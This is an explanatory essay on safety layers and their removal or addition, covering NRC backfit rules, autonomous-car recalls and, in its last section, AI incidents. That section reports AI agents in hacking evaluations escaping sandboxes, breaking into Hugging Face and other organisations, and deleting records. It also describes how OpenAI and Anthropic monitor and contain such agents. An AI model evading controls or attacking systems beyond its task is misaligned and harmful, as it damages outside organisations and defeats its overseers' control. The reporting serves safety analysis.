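American nuclear regulation has an unusual safeguard against adding too many safety requirements. A backfit is a change to the equipment, design or procedures of an already approved plant, required because the NRC has changed its rules or its interpretation of them. The eCFR's *§ 50.109 Backfitting* normally requires the NRC to analyse a backfit first, and to impose it only if it would substantially increase overall protection and that increase justifies the direct and indirect costs. The analysis can cover the cost of shutting the plant down and whether the change would make the plant more complicated to run. Considering added complexity might have prevented the loose plate at Fermi 1.

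The NRC does not have to pass this test in three cases:

- The plant needs the change to comply with its licence, existing rules or its own written commitments.
- The change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public.
- The NRC is defining or redefining how much protection counts as adequate.

If a change is needed for adequate protection, the NRC must order it whatever it costs, though the agency can consider cost when choosing between two adequate methods. The NRC ordered the measures that became FLEX on this basis, so it did not have to show that they were worth the money. This exception gives the agency a lot of discretion, because no law sets a numerical level of risk that counts as adequate.

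The backfit rule requires the NRC to provide evidence for a new requirement but not to justify an old one again. A regulator could apply the same test to existing requirements by asking whether each would pass if it were proposed today.

### Two ways to justify removal

An equivalence argument is that a layer can be removed because other layers already do the same job in the same conditions. One of the contractors in the Australian study described a company that could see its vehicles' positions in real time and was in constant contact with their drivers, but still made the drivers fill in a form about each journey. Before removing the form as redundant, the company would need to check what happens when a vehicle is out of range. If the tracking and the phone both stop working there, the form may be the only record of where the driver was going.

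The other approach is to remove the layer as a trial and measure the result. The organisation suspends a check in some places, keeps it in others, and decides in advance which results would bring it back. The trial should count errors that get through rather than accidents, which are usually too rare to show a difference. EcoPortal suggests starting with the practices that employees find least helpful. This is reasonable for routine paperwork but riskier for a layer that guards against something most employees will never see.

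Trials of removing safety layers seem to be uncommon. Lim and colleagues say that nobody has tested what happens when construction companies remove supposed clutter. European regulators instead let each airline decide, based on its own risk assessment, whether to keep the two-person cockpit rule.

### Rewriting the nuclear rules

The NRC is now trying to remove or loosen requirements on a large scale. In April 2025 President Trump ordered it and other energy regulators to put expiry dates on certain regulations, according to Nuclear News' *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* (2025). In May he also ordered a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's rules.

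The first requirement to cause a serious dispute was the aircraft impact assessment, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted in 2009, prompted by the attacks of September 2001. Designers of new reactors must show that if a large airliner hit the plant, the core would stay cooled or the containment would stay intact, with little action by the operators. In December 2025 the NRC proposed conditional expiry dates for this rule and several others. It received eleven comments and judged some of those on the aircraft rule serious enough to take that rule out of the proposal.

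The NRC went ahead separately in April 2026. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Moves to Again Sunset Aircraft Impact Assessment Rule* (2026) reports that objectors thought other regulations did not fully cover the danger and that the NRC had undervalued the rule's benefits. The NRC replied that applicants must still address aircraft hazards wherever adequate protection requires it, and that the rule's costs and design constraints outweighed its added benefits. The first part of this reply is an equivalence argument, which would fail if someone identified a weak design that the assessment would expose but the other regulations would allow.

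Larger proposals followed in the summer. One combines 17 measures on subjects including siting, emergency preparedness and quality assurance, according to POWER Magazine. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* puts the saving to industry at up to $1.86 billion, and quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying the proposal removes "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism".

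| Subject | Stage |
|---|---|
| Aircraft impact assessment | Final rule in April 2026, though the requirement stays in force for a time |
| Licensing, oversight and siting | Proposed in July 2026 |
| Radiation protection | Proposed in July 2026, with comments until 31 August |
| Earthquake design, reporting, and new requirements for existing plants | Proposed in September 2026 |
| Use of test data from government reactor projects | Final rule in October 2026 |
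| Contested licensing hearings | Final rule, for cases announced from 3 December 2026 |
| Reviews by the independent safety committee | Due to take effect on 1 February 2027, unless significant objections arrive by 17 December |

By early September the NRC had proposed nearly all of the rules the second order called for, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*. Few were final by early December. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the September package would also change how the NRC sets new requirements for existing plants. The backfit rule covers this, so the test for adding layers may change too.

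The radiation proposal would drop the principle that doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable", which pushes operators to reduce exposure even below the legal limits. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) explains that the NRC found the principle too subjective and likely to produce overly cautious assessments. But the NRC kept the underlying model, in which risk rises with dose and no dose is known to be completely safe. Under that model, reducing a dose below the limit still prevents some harm, so the case for dropping the principle depends on how much the reduction costs.

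Several of the changes affect the people who check the NRC's work. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, would no longer receive every application to renew a reactor's licence. It would also lose its power to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the NRC wants the committee to concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues, and expects to save about $390,000 a year at a 7 per cent discount rate. If preventing a death is worth $6 million, the reviews the NRC would cut need to prevent only one death every fifteen years to be worth keeping. Nobody knows whether they do, but the saving is small given that the committee checks all the other safety layers for mistakes.

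The NRC is also losing staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that those leaving are "the very senior, most experienced folks" (FedScoop, *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE*). The agency will therefore have fewer experienced people to notice if it wrongly removes a requirement.

However, objections have had some effect. After critics warned that the October rule on test data could lower standards, the NRC added a section confirming that the standards would not change. It also withdrew two proposals that would have made hearings harder for opponents of a licence, one of which would have limited representation by non-lawyers, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

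### Can the fourth signature go?

One participant in the Colorado study described a work permit that needed signatures from four departments, only one of which had relevant oversight. Suppose a manager wants to know whether the fourth signature can be removed. The figures in this example are invented, except for the $6 million value of preventing a death.

The site issues 2,000 permits a year, and the fourth signature takes 15 minutes of work and waiting each time. That is 500 hours a year, or $30,000 at $60 an hour.

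For one year, the four departments check every permit separately and record each fault before seeing what the others found. The fourth department finds 40 faults, but the other three together find 39 of them, so only one would have been missed without the fourth signature. If the departments had signed in sequence and the fourth had gone first, it would have got credit for all 40.

If one in every 1,000 such faults would kill somebody, catching one is worth $6,000. To justify its cost, the signature would have to catch five faults a year that no other check would catch. One catch in a year could be bad luck, but if the true average were five, the chance of seeing one or none would be only about 4 per cent. The manager can therefore be fairly confident that the signature isn't worth its cost. If there were two catches, there would be more doubt, and it would be sensible to collect a second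 year of records.

The answer changes if the permits are for more dangerous work, such as entering a tank that may contain poisonous gas. If one fault in 100 would be fatal, each catch is worth $60,000, and one catch every two years is enough to justify keeping the signature. It would then take about six years without a catch to be as confident that the signature could be removed. A faster method is to put known errors in practice permits and count how many get past the other three departments.

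The manager should also look at the one fault that only the fourth department found. If the department noticed that another crew would be working directly below, for example, the site could add a question about work below to the supervisor's form and still remove the department's signature.

The last step is a trial in which half the crews drop the fourth signature for six months. An auditor checks a sample of permits from both groups without knowing which ones had the signature. The three remaining departments may even check more carefully once they know that nobody will check after them. If clearly more faults get through without the signature, the manager restores it. If not, the manager records why it was removed, so that whoever investigates the next accident can see the evidence before asking to restore it.

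## What was added to automated cars after crashes?

Uber removed two safety layers from its automated test cars before one killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. It restored both before resuming testing. Cruise, Tesla and Waymo later responded to their accidents mainly with software updates. An update, including a faulty one, can reach thousands of cars within days.

### Uber's last layer

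The car in Tempe was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving software. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if needed. Volvo's collision-warning and automatic braking system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives two reasons for this. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so one could misread the other's signals, and the brakes were not designed to prioritize one command over another if they conflicted.

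Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee rode in each of Uber's automated cars and noted anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that simplified the note-taking and gave that job to the person in the driver's seat as well, which let the company run more cars. A camera filmed the operator, but managers rarely checked the video.

On the night of the crash, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was going about 45 miles an hour. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software ignored her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators routinely saw people do this.

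The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait a second before acting, to avoid braking hard for false alarms, and the car covered about 60 feet in that time. The car then sounded an alarm and began to slow gently, because Uber had ruled out emergency braking that could make a collision less severe but not prevent it. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, looked up about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

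The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It also found that disabling Volvo's system without fully replacing it had "removed a layer of safety redundancy". When Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, it had made these changes:

- Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking stayed on while Uber's software was driving.
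- Uber's software braked immediately in an emergency, even if it could only reduce the force of the impact.
- The software allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed.
- A second person rode in the car again.
- A camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds, and reported it to a supervisor.
- The top speed in testing was 25 miles an hour instead of 45.

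Uber had a good reason for disabling Volvo's automatic braking, since two systems that give conflicting commands can be dangerous, as the controller and TCAS were at Überlingen. But it later solved the problem by moving its radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo on when each system would have priority. It could presumably have done this before the crash.

The evidence that these changes would have saved the woman comes from simulations. Volvo modelled 20 variations of her movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its braking system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. In Uber's simulation, its new software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Volvo's result is more persuasive, because its system was already in the car that night, whereas Uber's engineers wrote the new software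 knowing which accident it had to prevent. Road tests could add little evidence at first, because in late 2019 Uber was still testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

### Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, according to TFLcar's *Cruise Launches Recall for 950 Robotaxis After Pedestrian Accident* (2023).

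Pulling over after a collision is normally a sensible safety layer, because a car that stops in a traffic lane after a minor bump can cause a second accident. But the software must correctly identify the type of collision. Cruise told NHTSA, the federal regulator of car safety, that its collision detection software could wrongly make a car pull over when a pedestrian was low on the ground in front of it. In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and wrote an update to keep them stationary in such cases. A recall is the formal process for reporting and fixing a safety defect, and a software recall doesn't have to involve taking the car to a workshop.

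California had already withdrawn Cruise's permits for driverless cars, and the company had stopped driverless operations nationwide. Cruise said in Autonomous Vehicle International that it therefore installed the update first in test cars with a person behind the wheel. It restarted supervised driving in May 2024, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024). In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business and moved the work into driver assistance for ordinary cars.

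So the update never built up a record in driverless service, and Cruise would have needed a long one to know whether it worked. Cruise estimated that without the update a similar collision could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. To be 95 per cent confident that an event is rarer than once in 10 million miles, a company needs to drive about 30 million miles without one, or about 300 million miles for once in 100 million. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week in October 2025, by NHTSA's figures. At that rate, those distances would take between 15 weeks and almost three years. A company can find out much sooner whether an update works by staging the collision with a dummy on a test track.

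### Tesla's extra warnings

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. The driver's attention is therefore a safety layer, which the car's warnings are meant to maintain. After a two-year investigation covering roughly 1,000 crashes, NHTSA found that Autopilot gave drivers a false sense of security, according to ABC17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*. Taxi drivers in Munich similarly paid less attention once they had anti-lock brakes, though Autopilot takes over much more of the driving.

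In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars. NHTSA quotes the company as accepting that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". An update added alerts and more driver checks when Autosteer, the steering feature, was used off controlled-access highways or near traffic controls. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would eventually lose access to Autosteer, according to the part of the remedy that Teslarati reproduces.

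Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that the agency knew of at least 20 crashes in cars that had received the update. That number means little without the distance the cars had driven, since even a good remedy would not prevent every crash in a fleet of two million. NHTSA's own test was more informative, as its staff covered the cabin camera and found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began.

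NHTSA also objected that part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and that drivers could easily reverse it. Drivers who want to ignore the road are probably the least likely to turn on extra warnings. Tesla had released other updates that seemed to address the same concerns, and Auto Dealer Today reports that NHTSA wanted to know why those updates weren't part of the recall.

By late January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8 per cent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few recalls that require a workshop visit come close to that rate. However, the figure counts installations and doesn't measure whether the update had any effect on drivers.

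### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. In May 2025 it recalled software after its cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers. Its next recall, in December, was for a fault triggered by one of its own updates.

Waymo's cars had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It caused no known trouble at school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' movements. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way and drive on, while the bus's red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's chronology:

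| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | The new software reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | First known incident |
| October | Engineers identify the fault |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue an urgent fix |
| 5 to 17 November | The fix reaches all 3,067 cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |

Waymo linked the fault to 12 police citations and no collisions. The violations continued. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 by late November, when an NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it had a fix and would suspend service at school times (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). By January the count was 23, according to Education Week (2026).

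The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of the later incidents, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus, then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five human drivers. The updated software may have worked properly that morning until a person overruled it. Remote assistance is meant to help when the software is uncertain, but in this case the car would have been safer without it.

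In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents it knew of had happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo had installed the update in every car, according to NHTSA (2026). The update therefore did not end the problem, but it may still have had some effect, because the period after it was much longer than the two months before it. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Schools were closed for part of that time, so the cars had fewer chances to commit violations.

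### Floods and closed lanes

Waymo filed four more recalls in 2026. The table leaves out later fixes that were not part of them.

| Recall | Cars | Problem | First response | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 3,791 | Cars slowed for floodwater on faster roads but did not stop | Tighter weather limits and new maps, by 20 April | Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets |
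| June | 3,871 | Cars entered freeway construction zones | Freeway restrictions, then a software update | Cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn |
| November | 4,488 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | Freeway restrictions | Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy on 20 November |
| November | 4,488 | A car ignored a police officer's signal to stop | Software update, finished on 6 November | Too recent to judge |

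The number of cars in the flood recall comes from *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026), and the number in the November recalls comes from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

The freeway problem shows that a fix can address one version of a hazard and miss the next. In April, six cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or both.

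Waymo restricted freeway driving again and wrote an update that improved recognition, changed the priorities and slowed the car if it might be in a construction zone. It also gave remote assistants more ability to help. Cars began to return to the freeways on 25 June, and every car had the update by 29 June.

Between 1 October and 6 November, eight Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese summary of Waymo's filings. On 6 November, Waymo tightened the limits on where its cars could go, but three more entered closed lanes on 9 November. Two days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" to public safety. Waymo then stopped freeway service in its other markets, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving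 cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

The recall over hand signals followed a collision in May. A Waymo car stopped for a police officer directing traffic, but passing vehicles hid the officer from view. The software no longer treated the officer's signal as an order to stop, so the car moved off and hit another vehicle.

### What the crash rates leave out

*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human-driven vehicles. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the areas where it operates, adjusting for the roads its cars use. If the second figure is right, Waymo's cars have 18 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have about 100.

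An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) gives some independent support for an improving record. It found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year, but the company had also put more cars on the road. For example, if crashes triple while the distance driven quadruples, the rate falls by a quarter.

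A common criticism is that the average human driver is too easy a standard. The average includes drivers who are drunk or texting, and many who drive old cars without automatic braking. Beating it does not show that a robotaxi is safer than a sober driver in a new car. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA noted that it was drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. The relevant question is whether a careful driver would have gone more slowly there, which cannot be determined from an average crash rate.

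Waymo has also driven too few miles for a useful comparison of deaths. In the US, there is roughly one death for every 80 million miles driven. Waymo had passed 100 million miles by July 2025, and at two million a week it would have reached about 240 million by December 2026. Average drivers would have about three deaths over that distance. With so small a number, luck could make Waymo look much better or worse than it is. Much of this distance was also on city streets, because Waymo began offering freeway rides only in 2025.

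Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or from the closed lanes its cars entered in the autumn, so neither raised its crash rate. But they could have injured children or road workers. Waymo's cars may have a much better overall record than human drivers and still handle a few rare situations worse.

### One update for the whole fleet

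Waymo installed its school-bus fix in every car within 18 days of deciding to issue it, whereas American railroads took twelve years to install Positive Train Control after Congress required it. No earlier industry in this history could add a safety layer to all its equipment so quickly, or change it a month later at so little cost.

The drawback is that one faulty update can affect every car at once. If a human driver misreads a row of cones, the driver behind may still read it correctly, but Waymo's cars run the same software, so if one mishandles a situation, the next is likely to do the same. The shared software probably explains why five cars entered construction zones in Phoenix on one day in April and seven did so in the Bay Area on one day in May.

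Companies can limit the damage from a faulty update by releasing it to a few cars first. This catches common faults but can easily miss rare ones. The school-bus fault led to 12 citations in about seven weeks across the fleet. If Waymo had run the August software in only 5 per cent of its cars for that long, it could have expected 0.6 citations, with about a 55 per cent chance of none. Testing with many simulated school buses, or with one on a test track, would be a better way to find such a fault than waiting for cars to meet buses by chance.

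Quick software updates also make it tempting to fix each problem separately. Giving less weight to one hazard may make the car respond worse to another, as happened when a feature for keeping out of a bus's way led cars to pass it. Before each release, a company therefore has to retest situations that the update was not meant to change.

### How regulators check a software fix

In the United States, the manufacturer designs the remedy and can install it before NHTSA has judged whether it works. Waymo finished updating its cars three weeks before it filed the school-bus recall. It wrote that it had validated the update, but the recall report does not describe the tests. In 2019 the NTSB pointed out that NHTSA had no safety standard or test procedure for automated driving systems. It recommended requiring developers who test on public roads to submit safety assessments for NHTSA to evaluate.

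NHTSA first checks the recall paperwork. After Waymo filed the flood recall with only interim limits in place, NHTSA told it to submit an amended report describing the actual remedy. Manufacturers then report every quarter how many vehicles they have fixed.

If problems continue, NHTSA can open a recall query. Its staff look for incidents after the remedy, demand data from the company and sometimes test the vehicles. This can expose a weak fix, but only after cars have used it on public roads. NHTSA opened a query into Tesla's remedy after four months and one into Waymo's school-bus remedy after almost a year.

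Robotaxi companies need California's permission to operate, so the state can demand evidence first. Before its cars return to the state's freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. This is close to asking for a safety case on one subject. Meanwhile, Waymo is testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

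The most useful evidence from those tests would be how many closures the cars met and how many they tried to enter, because even a million miles of open freeway would not test how they respond to cones. If the cars met 300 closures and tried to enter none, the DMV could be about 95 per cent confident that they would try to enter fewer than one in 100. The closures would have to vary in layout, lighting and weather, because passing the same row of cones 300 times would test only one situation.

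## What did AI developers add after the incidents of 2025 and 2026?

AI developers can change a chatbot for every user overnight, as Waymo can change its cars. In April 2025, OpenAI had to undo such a change within days. The more serious incidents of 2026 happened while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing models without some of the safeguards that protect their customers. In response, both companies added safety layers to the tests.

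### Flattery and teenagers

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and sometimes endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked helpful on its own. One change rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. Together, the changes weakened the training signal that had limited flattery.

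OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. A few expert testers felt the model's manner was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and relied on the positive results. Afterwards it added such a test to its release checks and decided that bad behaviour could block a launch even when the measurements looked good.

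In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility and later argued in court that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. But the company also acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, four of them over suicides.

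OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. A parent and a teenager link their accounts, and the parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable or turn off features such as voice and memory. If the system detects signs that the teenager may be in acute distress, staff review the case and may alert the parent. Both must agree to link accounts, so the controls probably miss many of the families that most need them, as Tesla's optional warnings missed many of the drivers who most needed them.

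In January 2026, OpenAI extended age estimation across ChatGPT, where it works without anyone having to opt in. A model estimates whether the user is under 18 from signals such as the age of the account and the times of day it is used. If the estimate is under 18 or uncertain, ChatGPT applies stricter rules on subjects such as self-harm. Adults who get the stricter rules by mistake can prove their age.

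Such a system can restrict many adults even if it is fairly accurate. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and the model correctly identifies 90 of them but mistakes 5 per cent of the adults for minors. It would restrict 45 adults along with the 90 teenagers, so a third of the restricted users would be adults. Lowering that share would mean missing more teenagers.

Neither measure protects adults, who were six of the seven people in the November lawsuits. OpenAI relied mainly on retraining the model to protect them. In October 2025 it reported that an update made with advice from more than 170 clinicians had reduced inadequate responses in conversations about mental health by 65 to 80 per cent. OpenAI chose the test conversations and defined "inadequate" itself, so the figure shows that the model changed in the intended direction but doesn't measure how many people the update helped.

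### Which layers were missing in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could attack computer systems. In the test, called ExploitGym, an AI agent has to find and use a weakness in software. Some agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and looked for answers. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took private code and a limited amount of internal data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

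OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it describe which safety layers were working during the test. One missing layer was a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works.

| Layer | During the test |
|---|---|
| A separate sandbox for each run | Present |
| Limits on connections to outside systems | Present |
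| Security alerts for unusual network activity | Present |
| Classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests | Off |
| The standing instructions and software used in OpenAI's products | Not used |
| A second model that reviews risky actions before they happen | Not used |
| A monitor that reads the chain of thought | Not running on this test |

OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the classifiers, because they would have blocked the hacking it wanted to measure. It had less reason to leave out the monitor, which would have used more computing power but need not have affected the scores. OpenAI already ran this kind of monitor on much of its training and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, so, as with the brakes at Armagh, the safety layer existed but was missing where the accident happened.

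People at OpenAI had also seen warnings. In late May a team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have been able to. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that it didn't need to be stopped. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal service. It repaired the service and resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

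OpenAI did not investigate fully until an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. The managers handling the July alert had not understood the significance of what the team saw in May. OpenAI concedes in the technical report that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### OpenAI's additions

OpenAI announced its changes in two stages, on 18 and 26 August. Some were in force by then, and others were still plans.

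| Addition | What it does | Position in late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger sandboxes | Run risky code in a virtual machine, which separates it from the computer underneath | Required for high-risk work, with some projects still waiting to move |
| Two network barriers | Restrict connections once at the sandbox and again, separately, at the group of computers around it | Being introduced |
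| Staged monitoring | Looks for dangerous behaviour and alerts staff | Required whenever the most capable models used tools in training or evaluations |
| Wider alignment training | Rewards a model for stopping safely, staying within its task and distrusting orders from other agents | Being expanded |
| Shutdown tools | Stop every test of a chosen type across the company | In development |
| Clearer incident rules | Set out when staff must report a concern and who can stop a run | Being introduced |

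The alignment training addresses a cause that OpenAI could measure. A model that recognises an impossible task and stops has less reason to look for a way out. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

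The monitoring works in stages to limit the computing power it uses. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which need more computing power and examine the model's reasoning and the whole sequence of its actions. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If an alert is among the most serious, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and they are expected to pause the work if they can't.

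If OpenAI meets its target, staff could pause the work about an hour after the system detects a serious concern. That would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took three days to get from the internet into Hugging Face. The new default may matter as much as the speed. In June, the people on call could let the run continue without proving that it was safe. Under the new rule, they are expected to stop a run if they are unsure.

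OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot between projects. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on the latest models it intended to release. That pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

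OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). It had also concluded that Astra, an unreleased model that played no part in the attack, might be dangerous enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in its safety rules, at which it had committed to pausing development. The timing partly supports this account. OpenAI stopped risky work in its research systems immediately after the breach, but it extended monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools only after assessing the model on 7 August.

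The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI also decided to revise its safety rules. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought the effort looked genuine but told Axios that whether it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment.

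### Would the monitor have stopped the attack?

OpenAI claims that its new monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company made this judgement in hindsight, after its researchers had used lessons from the incident to make the monitoring better at recognising this type of behaviour, so the system should do well on records of that incident. Uber's simulation after the Tempe crash had the same weakness.

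A page would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. OpenAI's staff had already received alerts on 27 June and 5 July, but the tests continued or soon resumed. The claim is therefore more convincing for detection than for prevention, because prevention would also have depended on staff following the new rule to pause.

OpenAI has somewhat better evidence for the product safeguards it had left out than for the claim about the monitor, because it compared behaviour with and without them. After the incident, it built an evaluation that measures how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. Adding the standing instructions and software from its products cut that rate more than 100-fold in some cases. But OpenAI ran the experiments itself and called them preliminary, and a model in a reconstruction may behave differently from hundreds of agents working together.

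### Anthropic's single layer

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the organisations had noticed before Anthropic told them. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed.

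The same outside company had built all four tests. In each, Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a wrong setting had left internet access on. As at OpenAI, the models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking.

| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used a password or key from one of them to get into a security company's database |
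| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Broke into outside systems, but stopped when it realised they were real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task |

Unlike OpenAI's agents, which had to get past several controls, Claude had none to get past. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. The company had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but had generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

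Anthropic paused outside testing of its unreleased models' hacking abilities, and briefly paused its own testing. It then built a classifier to detect attempts to escape from a test and unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags either, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. This is much faster than waiting for staff to respond to an alert, but a false alarm ends a legitimate test.

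Outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking now have to commit to a set of rules:

- Run the test in a sealed sandbox with no internet access by default, and check the seal before every evaluation.
- Ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision, before the real test begins.
- Confirm that each task has a solution.
- State which systems and actions are allowed.
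- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, and stop the run if it goes out of bounds.

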